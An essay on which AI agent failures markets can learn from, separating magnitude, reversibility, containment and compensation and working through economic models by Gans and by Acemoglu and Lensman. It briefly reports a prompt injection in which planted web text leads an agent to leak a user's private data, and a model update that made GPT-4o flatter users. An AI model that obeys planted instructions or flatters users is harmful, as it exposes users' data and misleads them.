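# Irreversibility versus magnitude: which AI failures can be learned from

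## What it means for a failure to be large, permanent, contained or compensated

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, calling online services or sending messages. Its mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's bad paragraph to a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account, and somebody bears the loss. People often argue that these losses will keep AI well behaved, because customers drop products that hurt them, injured parties sue, and vendors fix the fault or lose the business. The argument is older than AI. *The Virtues of Failing Fast*, an Econlib essay on markets and policy in general, argues that most new ideas are terrible whoever has them, but that markets find and correct the mistakes quickly and policymakers do not.

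Market correction here means a change in an AI product that happens because customers, investors or liable parties bear or fear the losses its failures cause. It is a kind of trial and error, which only works if someone survives to try again. It is less clear whether every failure must therefore be small, or whether a failure can be enormous as long as someone can recover from it.

### How a failure turns into a better product

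Correction takes five steps. A harm occurs, someone notices it, someone traces it to the product, a party able to respond bears the loss, and the product changes. The correcting system is the people, firms and institutions that carry out these steps. They have to survive the failure, see its cause and be able to change the product. If any step is missing, people may learn nothing from a failure, even one that is small and easy to undo.

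Detection delay, the time between a failure and the moment someone able to respond notices it, is often long. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, says that people may not discover a security incident until days, weeks or even months later. The delay may be longer for AI agents. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that current agent frameworks (the software developers use to build agents) do not consistently generate the records a business needs to monitor its agents.

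Tracing a failure to its causes is harder still. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat an incident as the result of a chain of design and training choices, circumstances such as a web page containing malicious instructions, and errors in the agent's own reading or reasoning. To tell which of these mattered, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Even the vendor may not know the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

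The harm also has to fall on someone who can act on it. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* gives the example of a faulty booking agent that badly hurts a restaurant's profits. The restaurant may have no contract with the vendor, in which case it can complain and perhaps sue, but it has no subscription to cancel. Kolt (2024), a law review article on society-wide risks from AI, makes the general point that organisations that build AI systems do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society, so market forces are unlikely to deal with it. This problem can arise whether or not the harm is reversible.

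On the last step, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports a surge in AI harm incidents and takes it as a sign that prevention may be falling short. This is weak evidence against market correction, since wider use would raise the count even if every vendor fixed every fault it found. NIST's experience with security teams is stronger evidence. Its guide describes learning and improving as one of the most important parts of incident response and the part that teams most often leave out.

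### Four properties that vary separately

Ordinary words for a bad failure, such as "severe", combine several different properties. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines an impact as severe if it is grave, if it affects many people, or if the victims cannot easily return to their former position. This definition makes sense for a company deciding which human rights problem to tackle first, but it covers both a huge reversible harm and a modest permanent one. The difference between these may matter a great deal for learning from failure.

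A made-up case makes these properties easier to tell apart. A chain of five bakeries lets an AI agent manage its order records, and one night the agent deletes the records at one shop. The lost orders cost the business $50,000, and the shop has no copy of the records. The manager disconnects the agent before it reaches the other four shops. Nobody compensates the business for the loss.

Magnitude is the total loss that a failure causes before any recovery or payment, in money or another stated unit. If the lost orders had cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, only the magnitude would differ. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost a given party can restore the state before the failure. If the shop had an up-to-date copy of the records, the manager could restore them before opening time. The magnitude would still be $50,000, because it measures the loss that would stand without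 the recovery.

Containment means stopping a failure from spreading to more systems, people or copies after it starts. If the manager sleeps through the alarm and the agent works through all five shops, at a cost of $10,000 in each, the total is the same, but nobody has contained the failure. The equal totals are artificial, because a failure that spreads nearly always grows as well, which is why people so easily confuse containment with magnitude. Compensation is payment or another remedy that makes up for a loss without undoing it. If the vendor sends the bakeries $50,000, the money replaces the income but doesn't bring back the records.

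Incident responders already separate some of these properties. A NIST guide rates an incident's effect on services, its effect on information and the effort of recovery on three different scales. NIST considers an incident with a high impact on services and an easy recovery an ideal candidate for immediate action, whereas a team facing gigabytes of stolen data on a public site has no easy way to recover. Containment can also make a failure harder to reverse. In one of the guide's examples, an infected computer runs a program that regularly contacts another machine. When the response team pulls the network cable, the contact fails and the program overwrites the hard drive. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes mitigating a risk, by removing the weakness or adding controls, from transferring it, by sharing some of the consequences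 with another party. Insurance, the familiar form of transfer, compensates for a loss but leaves the fault in place.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains which incidents providers of high-risk AI systems must report, is less consistent in separating permanence from seriousness. A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a grave blackout that engineers fully repair within a day would not qualify on this ground. For property damage, however, the draft lists permanence as one of the factors that make harm serious.

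### Reversible for whom, by when and at what price

Whether an action is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party restoring that state must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Because of the authority requirement, the same deletion can be reversible for a database administrator but irreversible for the customer whose records were deleted.

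An "undo" button makes it easy to overlook the requirement about outsiders, because undoing a command does not undo its effects on them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release, and cancelling an agent's tool call does not remove data that the tool has already copied.

Whether a failure counts as permanent can depend on how long the repair takes. The European Commission treats the loss of a power substation as irreversible if replacing it would take years. A failure can also become permanent because the means of repair expires. If a company keeps backups for thirty days, a deletion that could have been reversed on day twenty is permanent if nobody notices it until day forty. Early on, nobody may know whether a failure is permanent. A provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days of learning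 of it, and the Commission's draft asks for an initial report when it is still unclear whether the disruption is irreversible.

Irreversibility can also be defined partly by cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that can change course in the middle of a task, classes an action as irreversible if no remedy exists or if the remedy is prohibitively expensive. Under this definition, whether an action is irreversible can depend on who pays for the remedy. A bank can afford to rebuild a month of transactions from paper records at a price that would put a bakery out of business.

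Reversibility comes in degrees. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on screening agents' actions before they run, credits earlier work with replacing the yes-or-no notion with a graded one. NIST's grades run from recovery in a predictable time with existing resources, through recovery that needs more resources or outside help, to "Not Recoverable". Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from actions with no effect to irreversible ones, and treat severity separately. They call a class in the middle "compensable", a term that needs care because software engineers use it for a second action that offsets the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. Such a message partly reverses the mistake to the extent that it restores the earlier state, but any part of it that makes up for what stays lost is compensation.

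Whether a mistake can be undone depends on circumstances, as small experiments by Waghmare and Sufi show. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague edited another paragraph of it, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's mistake but also the colleague's work in all four test files. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's work every time, but when both edits changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. The researchers also closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

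These synthetic tests are too few to give rates, but they show that the name of an action isn't enough to tell whether it can be reversed. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* presents reversibility roughly as if it were. The report usefully treats an action's stakes and its reversibility as separate reasons for monitoring, but its examples list deleting or overwriting data as irreversible without qualification. That is a sensible cautious default, though it is inaccurate as a description wherever a good backup exists.

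### The party harmed and the party that learns

The person who suffers a failure is often not the one who can learn from it. If a self-driving car injures a child, the harm to the child may be permanent, while the manufacturer may be able to learn from the failure the same week. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* notes that a human driver who illegally passes a school bus may or may not learn from it, whereas a properly validated software update can change the behaviour of thousands of vehicles at once.

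People can therefore learn from a failure even when the victim cannot undo it. NIST advises that once an attacker has posted sensitive data publicly, the team should not spend scarce effort on a long recovery, except on work to prevent the next such incident. For incidents rated "Not Recoverable" on its scale, NIST says to launch an investigation. A vendor may also learn nothing from a failure that was fully reversed, because the customer restored everything from a backup and never reported the fault.

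Several parties may also have something to learn from the same failure. Ezell and colleagues describe a prompt injection in which text planted on a web page causes an agent to send a user's private information to a stranger. The developer can screen the agent's inputs better, and whoever deploys the agent can block the malicious sites, but the user can do neither, and their information has already been exposed.

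### An illustration: twenty incidents and a $10 million reserve

A hypothetical example shows how magnitude and reversibility trade off. A vendor has $10 million in reserve and bears the whole loss from its product's failures. The vendor needs 20 incidents to find and fix a fault in the product.

| Kind of failure | Loss per incident before recovery | Share the vendor recovers within a week | Lasting loss over 20 incidents | Does the vendor reach the fix? |
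|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and permanent | $5 million | None | $100 million | No, two incidents exhaust the reserve |
| Large and mostly recoverable | $5 million | 95% | $5 million | Yes, if it can carry $5 million for a week |
| Small and permanent | $200,000 | None | $4 million | Yes |

Large recoverable failures and small permanent ones can thus cost about the same in the end, although each large incident is 25 times the size of a small one. The large ones are more dangerous. Before the twentieth large incident, the vendor has permanently lost $4.75 million. The remaining $5.25 million is barely enough to cover the last $5 million until the recovery comes in. Two large incidents in one week would require $10 million at once and put the vendor out of business, whereas the small failures could all happen in one afternoon without threatening it.

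The result is also sensitive to the recovery rate. If the vendor recovers 90% instead of 95%, each incident permanently costs $500,000, and after eleven of them the reserve is down to $4.5 million, too little to cover a twelfth. The example also assumes that the vendor notices each failure in time to recover the money, and that it looks for the fault as hard after a mostly recovered loss as it would after a lasting one, but neither assumption is obviously true.

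People who accept some version of market correction can take four positions on what it requires. The first is that failures must be small, so that the correcting system can withstand as many as it needs. The second is that failures may be large as long as someone can recover from them. This is somewhat similar to the view of Gans (2024), whose economic analysis finds a stronger case for adopting AI early and learning from use when adoption is reversible. The third position is that some party must be able and obliged to compensate for the loss. The fourth is that the correcting system must survive, whatever happens to a particular vendor or victim.

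## The view that failures must be small

The vendor with $10 million in reserve could survive twenty small failures in quick succession, but not two large ones. People who think that failures must be small start from this asymmetry. They argue that firms and societies learn by making mistakes but cannot know in advance which mistakes they will make, so the safest course is to make many small ones. A political scientist writing about technological risk and a management scholar writing about organisations made the best-known versions of this argument, both long before AI agents were sold.

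### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, defended trial and error in a letter of 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied to people who opposed trying a new technology without a guarantee against error that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and find out what is wrong. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, and more errors stay uncorrected.

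The letter also argues that preventing every small failure can make a catastrophe more likely. Guarding against every conceivable risk is expensive, and small producers can't afford it, so production moves to a few large organisations that respond to danger in the same way. A danger that nobody guarded against then hits all of them at once, after they have used the resources they need to respond on prevention. Wildavsky wanted a variety of energy sources for this reason, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

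Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the letter's argument into a general theory. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a long review by the sociologist James Short, says the book contrasts anticipation, in which central regulators try to prevent errors, with resilience, which relies on fast, decentralised trial and error. Wildavsky argues that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks, and that people must "sample the unknown in small doses" to stay practised at handling surprises. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a more admiring review, describes large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown, in which some are harmed but everyone else learns where the danger is.

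Wildavsky did not think every failure was worth having. In his letter, he concedes that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond, and he would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. According to Short, though, the book recommends anticipation over resilience only when people can predict what will change and know what to do about it. Because this test depends on knowledge rather than the size of the failure, applying it to AI agents would favour trial and error for the failures people understand least, some of which could be very large.

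Short also disputes the book's evidence. Wildavsky observes that society keeps getting safer despite a steady supply of new hazards, and infers that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many of these hazards already existed and scientists discovered them through better monitoring, some of which might not have happened without active governments. If he is right, learning depends partly on good record-keeping, which matters for AI agents because their software often keeps poor records.

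### Sitkin's conditions for a useful failure

Sitkin (1992), in *Learning Through Failure*, made the case for organisations, under the subtitle "The Strategy of Small Losses". Sim Sitkin's reasoning is that a small loss draws attention to a problem without provoking denial or threatening the organisation's survival. He did not think that smallness was enough, however. Cannon and Edmondson (2005), in *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)*, list his five conditions for an "intelligent" failure:

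- It results from a carefully planned action, which gives people an expectation to compare the result with.
- Its outcome was truly uncertain beforehand. People learn little from a failure they could have predicted.
- It is modest in scale.
- People respond to it promptly.
- It happens in a field they know well enough to understand what went wrong.

The deletion of the bakery chain's records would fail this test even if it had cost $500 rather than $50,000, because nobody planned it as an experiment and a manager who knows nothing about databases may not be able to tell what caused it. If the chain had tried the agent in one shop for a month, with a person checking its work each evening, it might have learned something from the same deletion. Sitkin's work therefore supports running small, deliberate trials that somebody is watching, which is a weaker claim than "failures must be small".

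### How small losses could teach more than large ones

A firm that is prepared to lose $5 million can lose it in one failure or in a thousand failures of $5,000 each. It is hard to tell a cause from a coincidence in a single failure, but the firm can compare a thousand failures to find what they have in common. Cannon and Edmondson give an example from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, where even expert radiologists misread 10–15% of mammograms. One misreading is weak evidence of a radiologist's ability, but Kim Adcock, a doctor there, used years of readings to give each radiologist feedback on their own errors.

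British fertility clinics offer some further support. Private clinics could choose patients with good prospects, while public clinics had to take everyone and so had more failed treatments at first. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reports that the public clinics then improved faster. Dahlin and colleagues attribute this to harder cases providing more information, so the improvement may not have come from the number of failures. They also note that experience usually improves performance at a decreasing rate, so the thousandth small loss probably improves it much less than the tenth.

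Small losses also let the learner survive to use the data, provided they don't all happen at once. Wildavsky's argument for backups and competing suppliers depends on parts failing independently, and AI agents may not fail independently. If a thousand businesses use agents built on the same model, and an update makes all the agents misread invoices, each business has a small loss but the vendor has a large one.

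The remaining mechanism is that people examine small failures more honestly. Karl Weick's *Small Wins*, a 1984 essay on social problems, argues that strong arousal interferes with diagnosis, so people often think better about something they regard as a "mere problem". *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a review of research on stress and crisis, predicts that a group facing an outside threat it thinks it can beat will close ranks, concentrate influence and ignore unusual solutions. A vendor might plausibly react this way to the prospect of a ruinous lawsuit, but not to owing a customer a $200 refund.

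But people won't necessarily report a failure just because it is small. Rita McGrath, a management scholar, points out that executives trained to stamp out variation find any failure intolerable. Dahlin and colleagues report that employees often keep quiet about errors because they don't trust their managers to look for the real causes. This distrust seems reasonable, since investigators had blamed operators for 70–80% of a set of industrial accidents, but a later re-examination put the figure at 30–40%. Bank of America told employees in its experimental branches to expect 30% of their experiments to fail, but they remained reluctant to experiment until management changed a reward system that was still based on routine performance.

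Hospitals fit the view least well. Their errors are many and mostly harm one patient at a time, so on this view hospitals should learn quickly. Dahlin and colleagues find little or no improvement, while the risk of dying in a car accident halved over 25 years and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%. The comparison shows that an industry can have many small failures and learn little, but it doesn't show that small failures teach less, because hospitals differ from railways in many other ways. Some accident studies also find that organisations improve more after costlier accidents.

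### Staged release as a limit on loss

Software companies apply a version of this view. In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users, measures the results, and widens access only if they are acceptable. The Carnegie Foundation, which applies similar methods to education, says that small tests reduce the consequences of failure when the risk is greatest, and that testers should expand only as their confidence grows.

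Suppose a vendor has one million users, and a fault in its new version costs one user in a thousand $200 each day. The vendor takes three days to notice the fault and withdraw the version. If everyone has the new version, 3,000 incidents cost $600,000. If 1% of users have it, 30 incidents cost $6,000, and 30 are probably enough to reveal the pattern. Even if the vendor takes twice as long because fewer users complain, the loss is only $12,000. Factories get a similar benefit from keeping little half-finished stock. Cannon and Edmondson note that a large stock hides a defect until workers have made many units with the same flaw.

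The benefit depends on what the developer measures and which results can stop the release. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that flattered users describes such a procedure. Internal experts tried the new version first, and then a small number of users received it. OpenAI looked at how these users rated the answers, which version they preferred and how they used it. A poor result on certain safety tests could block the launch, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but the users liked it, so OpenAI released it widely on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and then said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

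A larger trial group would probably not have helped, because flattery turns up in ordinary conversations and these users had already seen it and approved, which was part of the problem. Staged release limits the loss from a fault only if the fault causes visible harm during an early stage and somebody has agreed in advance that this harm is a reason to stop.

### When a few losses make up most of the total

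Many small incidents say little about the worst one if rare, enormous losses account for most of the damage. Suppose that an agent pays invoices, and that 999 out of every 1,000 incidents cost the vendor $1,000 while the remaining one costs $10 million. A thousand incidents then cost about $11 million on average, and the single large one accounts for 91% of this. If the incidents are independent, the vendor's experience will look like this:

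| Incidents so far | Chance that none has cost $10 million | Total loss if none has |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | $1 million |
| 3,000 | 5% | $3 million |

After a hundred incidents, the vendor will most likely think that an incident costs $1,000 on average, when the true figure is about $11,000. Its record so far would look the same as that of a product with no catastrophic failures, so a long run of cheap failures can make the vendor more confident without making it safer. The incident that finally corrects the estimate costs $10 million, which is the vendor's entire reserve.

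Defenders can reply that small and large failures often have the same cause. Cannon and Edmondson say that small everyday failures are usually the early warnings of a catastrophe, citing HIH, an Australian insurer that collapsed after managers hid early problems from the board. The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* makes the same claim, especially for interconnected tasks. Suppose the agent in the invoice example sometimes misplaces a decimal point, usually on a small invoice but very occasionally on a huge one. If the vendor fixes this after a hundred cheap incidents, it also prevents the $10 million loss.

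If the large loss happens because a criminal plants instructions in an invoice, however, fixing the decimal point won't prevent it. A catastrophe may also have no small version. Short notes that when the parts of a complex system are closely connected, both the chance and the seriousness of failure may grow in unknown ways, even if engineers can calculate each part's failure rate. Whether small failures are informative therefore depends on how often they share a cause with large ones, and there is little evidence on this. Case studies like that of HIH work backwards from a collapse, so they can't show how many similar warnings were not followed by one. Angeli, Meeus and Metz (2021) write in *All failures are not made equal* that researchers still don't know whether different kinds of failure experience work together to prevent later failures.

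A better reply is to make large losses impossible rather than try to predict them. If the vendor stops the agent from paying more than $5,000 at a time, a thousand incidents cost about $1 million instead of $11 million, and nobody has to know where the rare large loss would have come from. The vendor must also limit the agent's total payments, since two thousand payments of $5,000 also come to $10 million. Under these limits, a person has to handle every large invoice, and the vendor learns only how the agent behaves with small ones. Raising the limit to $500,000 therefore starts a new trial, and the agent's spotless record with small invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle larger ones.

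### Small losses that nobody adds up

Small permanent losses can also add up to a large one without anybody noticing. For example, the bakery chain's agent might tidy the customer records every night and damage one record in a thousand, chosen at random. No single night would look alarming, but after a year 31% of the records would be damaged. If the chain kept backups for thirty days, the damage to 28% of all records would be too old to repair. Had the agent damaged a third of the records on the first night, the manager would have noticed in the morning and restored them all.

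Cannon and Edmondson find that organisations investigate catastrophes but chronically neglect small failures, which counts against Sitkin's idea that small losses attract attention. The chief executive of Mattel, the toy company, missed the firm's earnings forecasts for four quarters in a row without acknowledging it. People may also notice each small problem and still misjudge the total. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) study how familiar interruptions can lead to an organisation's collapse, and suspect that the relationship is more complicated than "the more there are, the worse things get". If that is right, a team that copes well with ten interruptions a day may cope less than half as well with twenty.

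Defenders can fairly reply that the bakery has had one year-long failure rather than 365 small ones, and that the magnitude of that failure is the total loss. Sitkin's conditions would exclude it anyway, since nobody responded promptly. This reply meets the objection but makes the view harder to apply, because someone must now keep a running total and decide which incidents belong together, and because a loss can be too small to be useful as well as too large.

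Proponents of this view must also say for whom the loss is small. In the earlier example, a permanent loss of $200,000 was 2% of the vendor's reserve, but it might close a bakery. Short criticises Wildavsky for adding up society's benefits and harms while saying little about who receives them, and doubts that vague future benefits will reassure people who suffer from others' mistakes. A vendor also has less reason to prevent small losses when its customers bear them, and Short questions whether companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that makes products safer.

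### What a defender can still claim

The best remaining argument for keeping failures small is that people can limit the size of a failure before they know anything else about it. Undoing a mistake depends on who acts on it in the meantime and whether the backups work, and compensation for it may depend on an insurer or a court. But a bakery can restrict its agent to one shop and $500 of spending a day without knowing what the agent might do wrong. This is a good reason to start small with a new kind of agent whose faults are unfamiliar.

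This does not show that every useful failure must be small. The vendor that recovered 95% of its money could learn from much larger failures if they were far enough apart. A limit on users or spending also doesn't always limit the harm. An agent that works in one shop and can't spend money can still leak the password to the records of all five shops.

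## The view that failures must be recoverable

An agent in a shop might make a $500 mistake that nobody can undo, such as sending customers' home addresses to a stranger, or a $500,000 mistake that the manager undoes before opening time. People who think that failures must be recoverable worry more about the $500 mistake. They argue that people gain from a failure only if they can still act on what they learned from it. A firm that discovers it has chosen a bad agent can act on this if it can go back to its old system, but not if it has already dismissed the staff who ran that system.

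"Recoverable" can mean that people can restore what a failure destroyed, that they can stop using the technology that caused it, or merely that they can keep making decisions afterwards. Much of the theory behind this view assumes only that people can stop using the technology, so the size of a failure may matter more than the view suggests.

### Why it pays to keep a choice open

Suppose the bakery chain can replace its ordering system with an AI agent. There is an 80% chance that the agent works and saves $20,000 a year, and a 20% chance that it fails and costs $60,000 a year. The chain will know which after one year. The agent is worth $4,000 a year on average, or $8,000 over two years if the chain scraps its old system on the first day. If the chain keeps the old system, the second year is worth $16,000 on average instead of $4,000, because the chain will keep the agent only if it works.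 It should therefore be willing to pay up to $12,000 to keep the old system available.

The chain might also learn about the agent by watching another bakery use it. If so, and if adopting the agent means scrapping the old system, waiting a year is worth $16,000, twice as much as adopting now, even though the agent already looks profitable. Economists call the benefit of waiting in such cases quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and credits the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, to Claude Henry, who all published in 1974. Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop wilderness that could not be restored, and concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent.

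Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the bakery chain never found out whether the agent worked, it would gain nothing by waiting and have no reason to pay for the old system. Recoverability therefore depends heavily on detection. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

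The size of a failure matters even when the failure is reversible. If a bad agent would cost $600,000 a year instead of $60,000, the chain would lose $104,000 on average in the first year, and the option of returning to the old system would recoup only $16,000 in the second. In that case, the chain should not adopt the agent.

### Collingridge's preference for correctable technologies

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, turned similar reasoning into advice on which technologies to choose. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) starts from a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and other technologies depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, so he advised decision-makers to choose options whose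 mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

Gans sees a similar danger in AI research. Military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear power technologies, and the industry then found it hard to switch to safer or more efficient ones. If most AI developers pursue one architecture, it may have advanced so far by the time its harms appear that regulators have no practical alternative to offer. Gans therefore suggests that governments fund currently unfashionable architectures. The bakery chain could similarly keep its order records in a format that other suppliers' software can read.

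Collingridge wanted mistakes to be correctable and also to do little damage while they lasted, so a huge loss that takes a year to correct would do badly on his test. *The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that governance must shift from remediation to prevention because audits, penalties and model updates can't restore a system after irreversible harm. The premise is right, but a model update may still stop an agent that leaked one customer's address from leaking another's.

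### Gans's model of adopting in order to learn

Gans's economic model of the trade-off has a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses. The planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. AI has a probability μ of being harmful, in which case full adoption also causes damage d in each period, where d is greater than b. The planner multiplies second-period gains and losses by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1.

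The planner can learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding this out by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. With full adoption, the planner would therefore know by then whether AI is harmful.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption is worth b − μd on average in the first period. The planner then continues only if AI has proved harmless, which happens with probability 1 − μ, so the second period is worth δ(1 − μ)b. Adoption is worthwhile if the total is positive:

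b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, or equivalently μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The formula for adoption in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but Gans's own payoffs give a plus sign. If b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a 46% chance of harm under the printed formula, but it makes society worse off on average once that chance exceeds 32%.

If adoption is irreversible, everything the planner adopts in the first period stays in use in the second. To see when full adoption is best, consider holding back a last small portion. For each unit held back, society gives up b − μd on average in the first period. But if AI proves harmful, that unit escapes a net loss of d − b in the second period, which is worth δμ(d − b) on average. The planner should therefore adopt fully only if b − μd is at least as large as δμ(d − b), which means:

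μ ≤ b / ((1 + δ)d − δb)

With b = 1 and δ = 0.9, these are the highest probabilities of harm at which the planner should adopt AI fully:

| | Damage of 5 | Damage of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | 32% | 3.7% |
| Adoption is irreversible | 12% | 1.1% |

For example, if the damage is 5 and the chance of harm is 15%, the planner should adopt AI everywhere when adoption is reversible, but hold some back when it isn't. Reversibility strengthens the case for adopting early in this sense, as Gans (2025) writes in the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*.

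However, the table also shows that the size of the damage matters a lot. Reversibility roughly triples the acceptable probability of harm, while a tenfold increase in damage divides it by about nine if adoption is reversible and eleven if it isn't. In this two-period model, reversibility can't multiply the acceptable probability by more than four, whatever the values of b, d and δ.

"Reversible" here only means that the planner can stop. Stopping prevents damage in the second period but doesn't undo damage from the first, so it is closer to containment than to restoration. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 column by Gans, gives the examples of leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that released ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments eventually banned both. A ban on leaded petrol keeps new lead out of the air, but it doesn't cure people already poisoned.

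Suppose instead that people could undo 90% of the first period's damage at no cost. Damage of 50 would then count as damage of 5, and the acceptable probability of harm would rise from 3.7% to 32%. This supports much better the view that failures may be large as long as people can recover from them. But the larger the failure, the larger the share of the damage they must be able to undo. If the damage were 500, they would have to undo 99% of it to keep the acceptable probability at 32%.

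Gans points out that policies that reduce damage can also reduce the reward for learning. When adoption is reversible, each unit of first-period adoption has an extra value of δμ(d − b), because it may reveal the harm in time to avoid the second-period loss. If μ = 10% and δ = 0.9, this value is 0.36 when the damage is 5, but 0.09 when a safety measure cuts the damage to 2. Society is still better off with the lower damage, even though it has less reason to look for the cause.

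### What happens if everyone can switch back

In Gans's model, the planner learns about harm only at the end of a period. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can respond at once. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage until it stops using it. Most sectors would then want to switch back, but each has a probability η of being unable to.

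Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if:

yearly gain from the new technology > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is. The loss from being stuck is the value of all future output the sector could have had from the old technology, plus the new technology's damage minus its output from then on.

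An example shows how size and permanence interact. Suppose the old technology produces 1 unit a year in some sector and the new one produces 1.2, so that the yearly gain is 0.2. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the technology is disastrous. For the other numbers, it is convenient to use those in the 2023 working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman: a discount rate of 4%, yearly growth of 2% for the old technology and 2.6% for the new one, and λ = 0.05. The expected loss for each year of using the new technology is then:

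| Chance that the sector can't switch back | Damage is 3 times output | Damage is 30 times output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the size of the damage doesn't matter. A sector that is certain it can switch back should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, even if the possible damage is a thousand times its output. This is the clearest statement of the view that only permanence matters, but it is a limiting case, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that η is always greater than zero. In every other row, size and permanence multiply each other. If the damage is 3 times output, the sector can tolerate a 10% chance of being stuck. If the damage is 30 times output, it must wait unless that chance falls to about 1.6%.

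Private firms often won't wait. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm bears only part of the damage it causes, so it adopts too early. If the damage is 30 times output but the firm bears a tenth of it, the firm will decide as if it were in the column for 3 times output and accept a 10% chance of being stuck, which society shouldn't. Liability could change this by making the firm pay for more of the damage.

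Size has no effect in the bottom row only because the model assumes that disasters are noticed immediately and that damage, which builds up over time, stops as soon as a sector switches back. If detection took time, size would matter, and it would matter more the longer the delay. If nobody noticed for a year, a sector with damage of 30 times output would have an expected loss of about 0.18 per year of use, nearly as large as its gain, even if it could always switch back. At 300 times output, the expected loss would be 1.8.

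AI agents often do their damage all at once. If a bakery chain's agent deletes the order records or sends customers' addresses to a stranger, switching it off afterwards prevents the next incident but doesn't reduce the harm from this one. The size of that harm matters in full unless somebody can restore what the agent destroyed, which depends on whether the chain has working backups or undo tools.

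### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend slow adoption partly because they assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, the chance that a technology is disastrous falls as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how many sectors use it. With the working paper's numbers, a 20% chance falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster. If half the sectors could not switch back, full adoption takes about forty years, or almost sixty if the new technology improves faster. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, so society loses more by being stuck with it.

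They defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's article, says that the harm from misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers is hard to assess without deploying AI in real markets.

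The two assumptions lead to different advice even when adoption is fully reversible. In Gans's example with a benefit of 1 and damage of 5, a planner who can learn without adopting should wait if the chance of harm is above 20%, because the average damage in the first period would exceed the benefit and the planner would learn nothing extra by adopting. If the planner can learn only by adopting, adoption is worthwhile up to a 32% chance of harm. At 30%, adopting loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but the second period is worth 0.63 because the planner will continue only if AI has proved harmless.

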